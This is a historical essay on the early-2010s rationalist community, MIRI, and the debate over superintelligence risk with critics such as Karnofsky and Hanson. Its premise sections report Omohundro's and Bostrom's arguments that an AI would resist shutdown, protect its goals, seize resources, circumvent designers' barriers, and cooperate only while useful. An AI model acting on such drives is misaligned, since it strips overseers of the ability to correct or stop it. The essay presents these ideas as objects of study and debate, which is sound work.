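# The rationalist community, superintelligence risk and its sceptics in the early 2010s

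## Who were the rationalists, and what did they fear from superintelligence?

The rationalist community is a movement that formed in the late 2000s around a few blogs, chiefly Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, joined in 2013 by Slate Star Codex. Its members study how people reason badly and try to reason better themselves, both in judging what is true and in choosing how to act. Many of them also believe that a superintelligence, meaning a machine or any other mind that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field, could destroy humanity. In the early 2010s they took this argument to donors, scientists and the public, and asked them to rank the danger above almost every other cause. Some outsiders responded to the argument, but many declined to.

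### The institutions, 2000 to 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the movement's institutions, in 2000 with donations from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It called itself the Singularity Institute until January 2013. (Futurists use "the singularity" to mean the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and the past is no longer a guide to the future.) MIRI at first aimed to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky then came to worry that future systems might become superintelligent and dangerous. From 2005, by then in Silicon Valley, the institute worked on identifying and managing that danger, which AI scientists largely ignored. Its staff later omitted this change of mind, writing in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the institute had argued since its founding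 that self-improving AI threatens the species.

In 2006 MIRI started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. That November, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a new group blog about human rationality. Yudkowsky wrote the essays that rationalists call "the Sequences" between 2006 and 2009. Most of them first appeared on the blog, and they later came out as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

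The Sequences became the community's shared reading, and much of its vocabulary comes from them. They discuss at length cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement documented by psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman, and Bayesian inference, a rule for how far to change one's mind in response to evidence. Suppose someone gives a claim odds of one to nine, a probability of 10%, and then finds evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to three to nine, a probability of 25%, so it would be a mistake either to become certain or to stay at 10%.

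In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays from Overcoming Bias to LessWrong, a new site where anyone who registered could contribute. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. From 2010 LessWrong gained many of its readers through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial in which Yudkowsky rewrote the children's books around a young scientist. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had discovered the site through the story. Readers who came for the story could go on to read the essays on bias and later encounter the argument about machines. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), openly described LessWrong and the Summit in its newsletter as twelve years of movement-building that had given the institute supporters and potential researchers.

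The Center for Applied Rationality, which sells workshops on how to reason better, split off from MIRI in 2012. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded it. In December MIRI announced that it had sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and would give up its old name to avoid confusion. It put most of the proceeds into a fund for a research team. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI would now spend a much larger share of its money on research, because the community had grown big enough to supply qualified people, if MIRI could afford them.

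MIRI was a small organisation. Its winter appeal of 2012 sought $115,000, which a few large donors had promised to match, and the year before, its offices had been four apartments in downtown Berkeley. Its research in November 2012 included a one-week mathematics workshop with four participants, who afterwards estimated that their result was worth one to three papers. In 2013 Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular writers, launched Slate Star Codex, and much of the community's attention followed him there.

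### Oxford and effective altruism

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre in Oxford University's philosophy faculty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. The institute had academic standing that MIRI lacked, but the two bodies shared people and projects. MIRI published Hanson's long dispute with Yudkowsky over how suddenly machines would overtake people as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), and the title page identifies Hanson as a research associate at Oxford. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter to a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI co-wrote a study of AI forecasts. In his main paper of 2012, Bostrom thanked Muehlhauser, among others, for comments.

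Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good, took its name in 2011 and drew on both places. Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford institute, had founded Giving What We Can, which promotes giving to effective charities, and the institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. But as late as 2016, only about a fifth of LessWrong users (664 of 3,060) called themselves effective altruists.

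### The argument as it stood around 2012

Rationalists pieced together their case for fearing superintelligence from several authors' work, which spanned almost fifty years. Muehlhauser and Salamon surveyed it for MIRI in a 2012 paper, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". The case has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human-level AI is possible this century. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, an early abstract for the survey paper, claimed only that people may build such a machine in that time, and Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that nobody really knows when. A householder who cannot say in which year the boiler will fail still has reason to put money aside for it.

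2. Such a machine could improve itself quickly. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would design a better machine, which would design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". A carpenter does something similar on a small scale when he uses a crude workbench to build a good one, and the good one to build furniture he could not have made before.

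3. A highly capable system can pursue almost any goal. This is what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis: how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants can vary independently. A satellite navigator finds the fastest road to a hospital and the fastest road to a bank robbery equally well.

4. Most goals give such a system reasons to gain resources and to resist interference. Omohundro (2008), an American computer scientist, made the case with a chess-playing robot, and Bostrom generalised it as the instrumental convergence thesis. One woman may be saving for a yacht and another for a year in a convent, and both would like a pay rise.

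5. So a superintelligence is dangerous unless its makers deliberately give it goals compatible with ours. On MIRI's account in 2012 the harm need not involve any hostility, since the machine might simply use up the carbon, oxygen or space that people need to live. A farmer who drains a meadow to grow wheat has nothing against the frogs.

Yudkowsky called the alternative in the fifth step Friendly AI, meaning a highly capable AI whose goals are compatible with human values. "Friendly" describes what the AI is trying to bring about, so one with a pleasant manner could still be unfriendly. The research team that MIRI wanted to fund in 2012 was to work on Friendly AI.

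The term for what is at stake, "existential risk", comes from Bostrom, who defined it in 2002 as a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. Most later writers use his definition. In 2012 MIRI's staff used the term more strictly, to mean the destruction of the whole species, so a disaster that killed 99% of people would count only as a global catastrophe.

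### How the premises work

The first premise is weaker than many people supposed. Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a timeline. Many forecasters expected AI to arrive some 15 to 25 years after the time they were writing, whatever the decade, and experts' predictions did not clearly differ from other people's. The Singularity Institute's newsletter summarised the study for supporters and advised them to distrust every date, including the distant ones, and to plan for a wide range.

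In a passage that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes at length in his essay *Technological Singularity*, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built before the end of the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, he declared in the first sentence of his paper that human survival depends on building the machine early. The rationalists kept his reasoning about an intelligence explosion but gave most of their attention to his condition that the machine be docile.

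An obvious objection to the third premise is that a truly intelligent being would see what is right and want to do it. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he leaves open whether a fully rational being would need something more. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. Even if this indifference is irrational, the man could still be a superb planner, and would schedule his pain for Tuesdays. Similarly, Bostrom argues, there could be moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, but a machine might plan brilliantly without having the abilities needed to grasp them.

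Bostrom also warns against imagining the machine as a kind of person. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, the old pulp magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women, as if a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would find humans attractive. An AI could be stranger than such a monster because it would not have evolved at all. Bostrom's own examples are machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. He expects goals like these to be easier to build into a machine than human ones. The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds could exist, and it does not imply that programmers would know how to give a machine the goal they intended.

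Omohundro set out the reasoning behind the fourth premise in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, later published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His argument applies to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however engineers have built it. Suppose a robot's goal is to win at chess. A better algorithm would improve all its future games, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a careless rewrite might change that goal, and a robot that no longer aimed to win at chess would win fewer games. It can't play when it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. More computing power, energy and matter would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them. It would have these reasons even if nobody had programmed in ambition or a fear of death. If the designers put up barriers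 to stop the robot changing itself, it will treat them as problems to solve.

The talk also relies on the expected utility theorem, a result from economics. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off, and anyone who notices can take money from him. An agent avoids this kind of exploitation only if it behaves as though it gave every outcome a value, multiplied each value by the outcome's probability, and chose the action with the highest total. This is called maximising expected utility. A machine that could inspect its own workings would have reason to remove such flaws before anyone exploited them. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems of very different designs would come to resemble one another, each a single-minded maximiser of its original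 goals. He allowed for odd cases, including one he credited to Carl Shulman, later a MIRI researcher, in which a machine alters its own goals to value revenge because a visible taste for revenge deters attackers.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge, and people can have a reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without having an urge to do it. His own list has five entries: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He attaches conditions to each. An agent with strong rivals, for instance, may not benefit from seizing resources. But he doubts that a modest goal would make a machine safe. After making exactly 32 paperclips as instructed, a machine could go on gathering resources for ever to check its count, since each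 check slightly lowers the chance of a mistake and nothing else it could do would serve its goal better.

Bostrom also argued that a machine's good behaviour does not guarantee that it will remain safe. A machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it could produce more by destroying them, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had not.

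In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced his point about self-protection to the observation that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try not to be turned off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to his friends. When Omohundro first lectured on the subject, he expected people to agree that there was a problem and start designing safer systems. Videos of some of those lectures instead show audience members on their feet, red in the face and shouting.

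## Why did they rank superintelligence above other causes?

To rank superintelligence above other causes, the rationalists had to show that extinction would be far worse than other disasters, that hardly anyone else was trying to prevent it, and that a small group of researchers could lower the risk at a reasonable price. Someone could believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still give to a malaria charity, because the charity could buy bed nets immediately and nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe.

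### The size of the stakes

The usual source for the claim about stakes is a philosophy paper, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each, for a total of 10²³ people. The number is much larger if people could also live as computer simulations. Bostrom estimated that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷ or less, which gave him about 10³⁸ lives a century. Even on the biological estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

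Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to delay settling them by more than years or decades, whereas extinction would forfeit the whole period. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He wrote that for a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

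The conclusion depends on counting it as a loss when possible people never exist. Some utilitarians count only people who are alive or will come to exist anyway, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. For them, Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. That is a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. He added that if there was even a 1% chance that medicine would keep some of those people alive long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, they had an enormous amount to gain, but only if the technology arrived before they died of old age. Someone with a person-affecting view might therefore accept some extra risk of extinction to get the technology sooner.

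In January 2014, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about counting future people. Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, put the transcript online. Karnofsky thought any figure for the number of future people was guesswork, and doubted that causing someone to exist is comparable to saving someone's life. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think the two were equal either, but that the difference was less than tenfold. A tenfold discount hardly matters when the starting figure has 23 zeros. But someone who gives no weight to creating lives can accept all of Bostrom's claims about astronomy and still reject his ranking.

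Bostrom's argument covers every existential risk, including asteroids and plagues, so it does not by itself put AI first. To justify that ranking, rationalists pointed to how complete an AI catastrophe would be. At an Oxford conference in July 2008, organisers asked participants to estimate the chances of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median estimate of 5% that superintelligent AI would kill at least a billion people, and the same figure for it killing everyone. For the worst engineered pandemic, the medians were 10% and 2%. The poll was informal and the participants had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, so the exact numbers mean little, but they evidently thought a pandemic was much more likely than a superintelligence to leave survivors.

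Yudkowsky and Karnofsky agreed that most global catastrophes caused by bioterrorism or climate change would leave survivors. In the 2014 conversation, Karnofsky drew a pie chart for each threat, with a large area for global catastrophe and a thin slice for extinction, and Yudkowsky accepted both charts. They disagreed about how much the distinction mattered. Yudkowsky reasoned that a threat with a 90% chance of destroying the value of all future galaxies matters ninety times as much as a threat with a 1% chance. Karnofsky answered that the growth of the last few centuries is recent and poorly understood, and that any disaster of unprecedented size might end it for good. He saw little use in separating risks that could kill everyone from risks that could wreck civilisation but leave survivors.

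### Neglect and the small research group

MIRI's leaders thought the problem neglected. In another conversation with Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own" and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to do the work itself. Muehlhauser similarly said that he had moved the institute from studying strategy to technical research at the start of 2013 because nobody else would make the technical progress.

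Neglect matters to a donor because work on a problem has diminishing returns. The first people to work on it can take the most promising questions, which leaves less useful work for those who join later. If only a handful of people were working on Friendly AI, an extra researcher could take up a central question that nobody had tried. But a field may also be neglected because the people best qualified to judge it think it isn't worth pursuing.

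The work was also cheap, because MIRI saw the problem as largely mathematical, and the researchers needed no laboratory or large computers. Yudkowsky described his strategy as gathering people who could list all the theoretical problems blocking a Friendly AI, and then finding the money to pay them. Such a programme might cost a million dollars, which is little for an attempt to prevent human extinction. Muehlhauser hoped that technical problems would attract cleverer people than strategy papers had, and that those people would then think about strategy too.

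### A worked example

The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and a $1 million research programme reduces that chance to 9.9999%. The programme lowers the chance of dying this way by one in a million for each of the seven billion people alive. In expectation, it saves 7,000 lives at about $143 each.

In the early 2010s GiveWell estimated that its top-rated charities could save a life for an amount in the low thousands of dollars. At $143 per life the AI programme is far cheaper, even though the calculation ignores all future generations. But if the programme were a hundred times less effective and reduced the risk by one part in ten million, it would save 70 lives in expectation at about $14,300 each, and the donor should buy bed nets instead. Against a charity that saves a life for $3,000, the programme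 breaks even at a reduction of about one part in two million.

The 10% is a guess too, but moderate disagreement about it matters less. Replacing it with 5%, the median at the Oxford conference, only doubles the price, to $286. The estimate of the programme's effectiveness could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or a million without anyone noticing. A charity that distributes nets can compare deaths in villages with and without them, but nobody can compare worlds with and without MIRI, or test a theorem against a record of past superintelligences. So two people who agreed that the danger was real could still rank it differently entirely because of a number that neither could measure.

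The number could even be negative. Ian Turner, a commenter on GiveWell's blog, asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk caused the end of life instead. The question was reasonable, since MIRI itself had started out trying to speed up AI.

If the calculation includes future generations, and extinction would prevent 10²³ lives, the original programme saves 10¹⁷ lives in expectation, or a hundred billion per dollar. A programme a million times less effective would still save a hundred thousand per dollar. With stakes this large, the programme's effectiveness seems not to matter as long as it is above zero. Many people took this as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong.

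### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky himself had named this difficulty "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but a tiny probability multiplied by enough deaths still outweighs the loss of five dollars, and if the victim hesitates, the mugger can name a larger number. Anyone who decides strictly by expected value has to hand over the money. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes belief in God a good bet.

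Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, who was MIRI's president in 2010, both rejected the argument that even a tiny chance is enough. Yudkowsky argued that disaster was likely unless someone did the necessary work, so he did not need to multiply a remote chance by an enormous number. He also distinguished the very large numbers of astronomy from the mugger's far larger ones. In the 2014 conversation, Karnofsky wrote 3^^^3 on the whiteboard for the number of future lives, and Yudkowsky objected at once. The notation stands for a number too large for anyone to write out in digits, and Yudkowsky used such numbers when discussing the mugging. When Karnofsky joked that the more usual 10⁵⁰ was "almost the same", Yudkowsky called it the "wrongest thing" he had ever heard Karnofsky say.

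Others were less careful. Bostrom had written in 2003 that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventually settling space, this outweighs their effect on when it happens. He was comparing safety with speed, but the sentence is easily turned into a fund-raising appeal. In the comments under Karnofsky's GiveWell blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Paul Crowley asked whether anyone who valued total utility could think that a charity for people alive today came close to one that achieved "even a relatively small reduction in existential risk". Other commenters replied that one first had to be confident that the charity worked. Crowley disagreed. He thought it was enough for the expected reduction in risk to be "non-negligible". This condition avoided Pascal's mugging, but he gave no figure for what would count as negligible.

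Karnofsky agreed with Crowley's statement "if taken literally", but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that people should support existential-risk charities. He had discussed many proposals but was not convinced that any would improve humanity's chances more than ordinary good works, which also leave the world richer and more capable. He was also bothered that most of the arguments he heard would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the staff.

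The best reply came from Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked at Bostrom's institute. He pointed out that people often act sensibly on tiny probabilities. In some American swing states, one vote has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few would call voting there a mugging. Reducing existential risk by 1% would save 70 million lives in expectation, counting only people already alive, and Beckstead thought this more important than a good election result. So an effort with a one-in-ten-million chance of doing that would not be a mugging either. Such an effort lowers the risk by one in a billion in expectation, and he found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could do as much. He admitted that the comparison has a weakness, because a voter can count on millions of others to vote too, while few people were working on existential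 risk.

Beckstead's argument shows that acting on a small probability need not be absurd, but it doesn't come close to showing that AI should rank first. One billionth of seven billion people is seven people. By GiveWell's estimates, a donor could save seven lives for about $20,000, which is less than many regular donors give over a lifetime. To do more good than that, a donor to existential-risk work would need to have a larger effect than Beckstead's billionth or count future generations. Beckstead allowed that other things might have a higher expected return.

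Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He used "Pascal's mugging" to mean a case in which he had no idea of the probability, only a story with no serious evidence behind it, and yet could not bring himself to write down a number small enough to justify ignoring it. Beckstead countered that even vague probabilities have lower limits. He could not say how likely the copper market was to be doing very well in thirty years, but he would put the chance at one in a thousand or more. This argument works for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but Karnofsky was talking about the chance that MIRI would succeed, for which he could find no lower limit. He developed these doubts into a long critique of MIRI in 2012.

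### How far did members agree?

LessWrong's own surveys suggest that its readers were less united by fear of AI than outsiders often thought. Scott Alexander ran a survey every year from 2011 to 2014 and asked readers, among other things, which catastrophe they thought most likely. In 2012 he asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
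|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 |
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% |

Engineered pandemics came first every year, and unfriendly AI never received more than about one in six answers. In 2012 and 2013 it also came behind environmental collapse. In 2014, five people separated unfriendly AI and nuclear war. Respondents also didn't think catastrophe of any kind was very likely. According to *2011 Survey Results*, the median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a disaster on that scale.

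These figures do not directly measure how many members put AI first as a cause. A disaster that kills 90% of people can still leave hundreds of millions alive, and a reader could think a pandemic more likely to do that and a superintelligence more likely to kill everyone, as the participants in the Oxford poll apparently did. The deadline of 2100 also excluded later dangers. The median date respondents gave for the singularity was 2080 in 2011, up from 2067 in a smaller survey in 2009, and *2014 Survey Results* put it at 2090. At least a quarter of those who named a date in 2014 chose 2150 or later. They could have feared AI more than anything else and still have named another disaster as the most likely this century.

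One reader analysed 822 responses to the 2011 survey and found that members with closer ties to the community were more likely to name unfriendly AI and expected the singularity sooner. The reader measured closeness by how long members had been there, how many of the Sequences they had read, and how many votes their writing had received. The essays may have persuaded them, or people who were already worried may have read more of the essays, and one survey isn't enough to tell which. Another reader thought it looked bad for MIRI that 16.5% of all respondents named unfriendly AI when 38.5% had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences. Someone replied that critics would have called it groupthink if 83.5% had chosen AI instead.

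Bostrom's ethics had more support than the fear of AI. About 60% of respondents in both 2011 and 2014 accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their results and includes utilitarianism. In 2014 Alexander also asked readers to rate MIRI from 1 to 5. They gave its mission an average of 3.90 and its effectiveness 3.23. Readers were thus more sympathetic to the mission than confident that MIRI was achieving it, and the result of the worked example depends on the same doubt.

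At least three-quarters of the 1,011 people who reported their donations to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality in 2014 had given nothing. The average was $512, so a small number had given a great deal. More than a third of all respondents were students, so some of those who gave nothing may have wanted to give but lacked the money.

### Hanson's and Friedenbach's dissent

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how superintelligence would arrive, mainly on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a local and sudden takeoff, in which one project's AI learns to improve itself and far surpasses the rest of the world before anyone can respond. Hanson thought this unlikely. He studied past economic growth and expected machines to improve through the work of many firms that buy, copy and build on one another's advances, so that no single project gets far ahead. He thought growth might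 become many times faster than it is now, but expected the whole world economy to speed up together.

The disagreement bears directly on whether MIRI's work deserved priority. If one machine can take over in a matter of days, its makers have to get its goals right beforehand, and the few people who have worked out how to do so are worth almost any sum. If Hanson is right, mistakes will show up in weaker systems first, and the many firms that own those systems will have the money and a motive to correct them. Yudkowsky recognised the importance of this question. In the 2014 conversation he drew a diagram in which the path into the future divides into "business as usual" and "something weird happens". He explained that people who worry a great deal about existential risk expect both the disasters and the successes to come through the weird branch. As of October 2026, no machine had gone through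 such a takeoff, and the disagreement remained unresolved.

Mark Friedenbach objected to the way the community reached its conclusions. He ran a twice-monthly reading group on the Sequences, and while looking for opposing views to include, he decided that the essays taught bad habits. In his farewell post, *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), he complained that Yudkowsky drew definite conclusions about AI from thought experiments alone. Friedenbach wrote that before asking how probable something is, one should ask how uncertain the estimate is, and that if it is too uncertain, the data support no conclusion. He applied this to the case for giving AI risk priority, arguing that it was "impossible to determine with any accuracy" how great the risk from unfriendly AI was or what effect, if any, MIRI had on it.

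His example of the right approach was research on asteroids. When scientists realised that an impact could be catastrophic, they built telescopes to find asteroids' orbits, sent probes and collected meteorites to learn what asteroids are made of, fired projectiles at test targets to estimate the damage, and struck a comet with a spacecraft. He wanted similar work on AI, such as experiments on how these systems represent their goals and how well people can confine them. He thought the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with existential risk, was supporting such work and MIRI was not.

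One reply pointed out that asteroids are themselves an analogy, and reasoning by analogy was one of the faults Friedenbach had complained of. The commenter also doubted that the method would carry over. He wrote that a randomised trial of universes with and without MIRI would be welcome, but nobody knows how to run one, and a researcher who studies only what is easy to test may miss what matters most. This objection is partly fair, since astronomers already had asteroids to look at and in 2015 nobody had a superintelligence. But it doesn't answer Friedenbach's main point, because the difficulty of measuring MIRI's effect is no reason to assume that the effect is large.

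Friedenbach gave all his charitable donations to the SENS Research Foundation, which works on reversing ageing, and he wanted faster progress towards general AI so that it could be used in medicine. He thought LessWrong's hostility to such work was causing deaths, with 100,000 people dying every day of preventable causes. His position was close to one Bostrom had described in 2003, in which someone who cares about the people now alive has a reason to hurry.

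### What became of MIRI's plan

MIRI once thought it might build the first general AI itself, but in the strategy conversation Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that the work did not have to take place "in MIRI's basement". He said it would have to be done by a project far more concerned about safety than any that then existed, and concerned from the beginning. He had never had much hope of going to an ordinary AI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and handing over results that would make its machine safe.

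Yudkowsky had two reasons for thinking that safety could not be added at the end. First, a machine that rewrites its own code can make a mistake that permanently changes its goals, so any rewrite could be disastrous. Second, tests on a weaker machine give little information about a stronger one. A company might run a system ten thousand times in simulation without trouble, but its first action as a superintelligence in the real world would take place under different conditions. Yudkowsky trusted statistics to predict new cases drawn from the same conditions as the old ones, but he did not believe that statistical testing could give even a 90% assurance that a superintelligence would behave. Muehlhauser compared the task to writing autopilot software, where engineers choose a design that lets them guarantee certain things about its behaviour, even if another design would be quicker to build.

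Muehlhauser also said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which was very different from what MIRI would design. This was a serious difficulty for the plan, because a small group that insisted on the slower route would have to finish before much larger organisations taking the faster one, or persuade them to change course.

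Two machine-learning researchers who took part, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, were not convinced that safety had to come first in the design. Steinhardt thought that the more safety research was done, the later engineers could add safety to a system. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei expected that within ten or twenty years a company, probably Google, would build a system that could see about as well as a person. He thought nobody would fully understand how it worked, but he did not see why that alone should make a larger AI containing it dangerous. Yudkowsky accepted that such a vision system might be safe as a component, but he was much more pessimistic about trying to add good goals to a complete AI that had been built without safety in mind.

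The most capable AI systems of 2026 came from machine learning. They are large neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of data, and Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021. MIRI built none of these systems. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted its priorities in 2023 to policy and public communication, while continuing some technical research. It had come to believe that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards machines smarter than people until researchers understand such systems much better. It still ranked the danger first, but no longer relied on a small group of theorists to remove it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, took the warning to the general public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

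## How were outsiders pressed to engage with the argument?

MIRI needed money and researchers from outside its own circle, so its staff and supporters worked hard to get outsiders to listen. In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute, who listed "evangelism" among its activities, meaning interesting more people in the work and preparing for a team that could build a Friendly AI. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to publish MIRI's ideas in academia, wherever they might fit, partly to raise the group's prestige.

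The evidence of pressure on outsiders comes from public posts, transcripts and later recollections. These record the wording of particular requests but can't show how common such requests were, because people who ignored them, or refused and stayed away, rarely wrote about it. They also can't separate the effect of pressure from the effects of the argument itself and the news. Much of the evidence comes from Karnofsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who both wrote unusually full accounts and ended up closer to the rationalists than they began.

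### Requests to GiveWell

A recommendation from GiveWell would have brought MIRI donations from people who had never heard of LessWrong. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky wrote that people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate MIRI. By the time of the interview, he accepted that an unfriendly AI could end humanity, but he doubted that MIRI had the right team or the right approach. Some people had told him that the stakes were so high that he did not need to be convinced on either point. He rejected this as Pascal's mugging. MIRI's staff agreed, and said that others might use the argument on MIRI's behalf but that they themselves did not.

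Karnofsky told them that, "as an outsider", he would hold back until he saw impressive achievements. They called that fair, and had no immediate plans for extra money anyway. But they mentioned Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to MIRI's ideas. He had found none and become a donor. Karnofsky said that a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

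Tallinn's search is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who haven't studied an argument will probably fail to refute it, however many of them are asked. Karnofsky said in the same interview that he had seen few decisive answers to MIRI's arguments, but that this could be because the people best placed to give them were ignoring the institute.

### Tallinn's attempt to persuade Karnofsky

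Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, with Dario Amodei also on the line, and two dozen emails followed over the next six weeks. They agreed to publish the whole exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Tallinn began by putting the chance of people dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He compared his position to that of a terminally ill patient, who tries whatever might save him even if the timing is not ideal. Karnofsky doubted that an AI would take off as suddenly as MIRI expected. Tallinn answered that two people with such different estimates ought to sit down "for a day or so" and go over all their evidence and reasoning.

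Later in the call he argued that it was up to doubters to show that MIRI's activities could not be useful. Human intelligence had disrupted the whole planet in 100,000 years, he said, so he could hardly imagine a far greater intelligence leaving the world as it was. This reversed the usual burden of proof, in which a charity has to show that its work helps, and it gave donors a much harder task than they normally face, because hardly anyone can prove that a piece of research will never be useful.

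Tallinn also said it was as though they were trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might be so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky said that even if there was a bomb, none of them knew anything about bombs, so they should put their energy into something else.

The two men made more progress by email. Karnofsky suggested that a very powerful AI might work like Google Maps, giving advice and leaving the user to act on it, and Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he had not considered. From then on, Tallinn tried to find exactly where they disagreed. He set secondary issues aside, listed four things that Karnofsky would have to show, and restated Karnofsky's view as a chain of claims held with at least 99% confidence. Tallinn gave the chain a probability of less than 10%, because it contained too many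 "ands", and probably less than 1% after weighing the other evidence.

Karnofsky answered that this was close enough for their purposes, though his own wording would have sounded more reasonable. He added that anyone can rephrase a prediction to make it seem to depend on any number of "ands". He thought MIRI's work, by contrast, would be useful only if a long series of questionable things were true.

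Neither Karnofsky nor Tallinn changed the other's mind. Karnofsky concluded that they differed mainly over how to handle uncertainty and how people would use an AI, and hardly at all over computer science. He had explained in May that he would change his mind if he heard a persuasive argument on the substance or saw broad enough agreement among people who ought to know better than he did, but Tallinn could offer only an argument.

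Tallinn also remarked that their correspondence was the kind of discussion MIRI engaged in, and hoped that if Karnofsky saw value in it, he would see value in all such discussions. He added a smiley, but on this reasoning anyone who answers the argument has already given some support to the people making it. Karnofsky replied that he did value such discussions but thought MIRI had chosen a particularly unhelpful subset of them. The exchange was a burden on Tallinn too, who complained that it was taking time he needed to prepare a talk.

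### Reading lists and diagnoses

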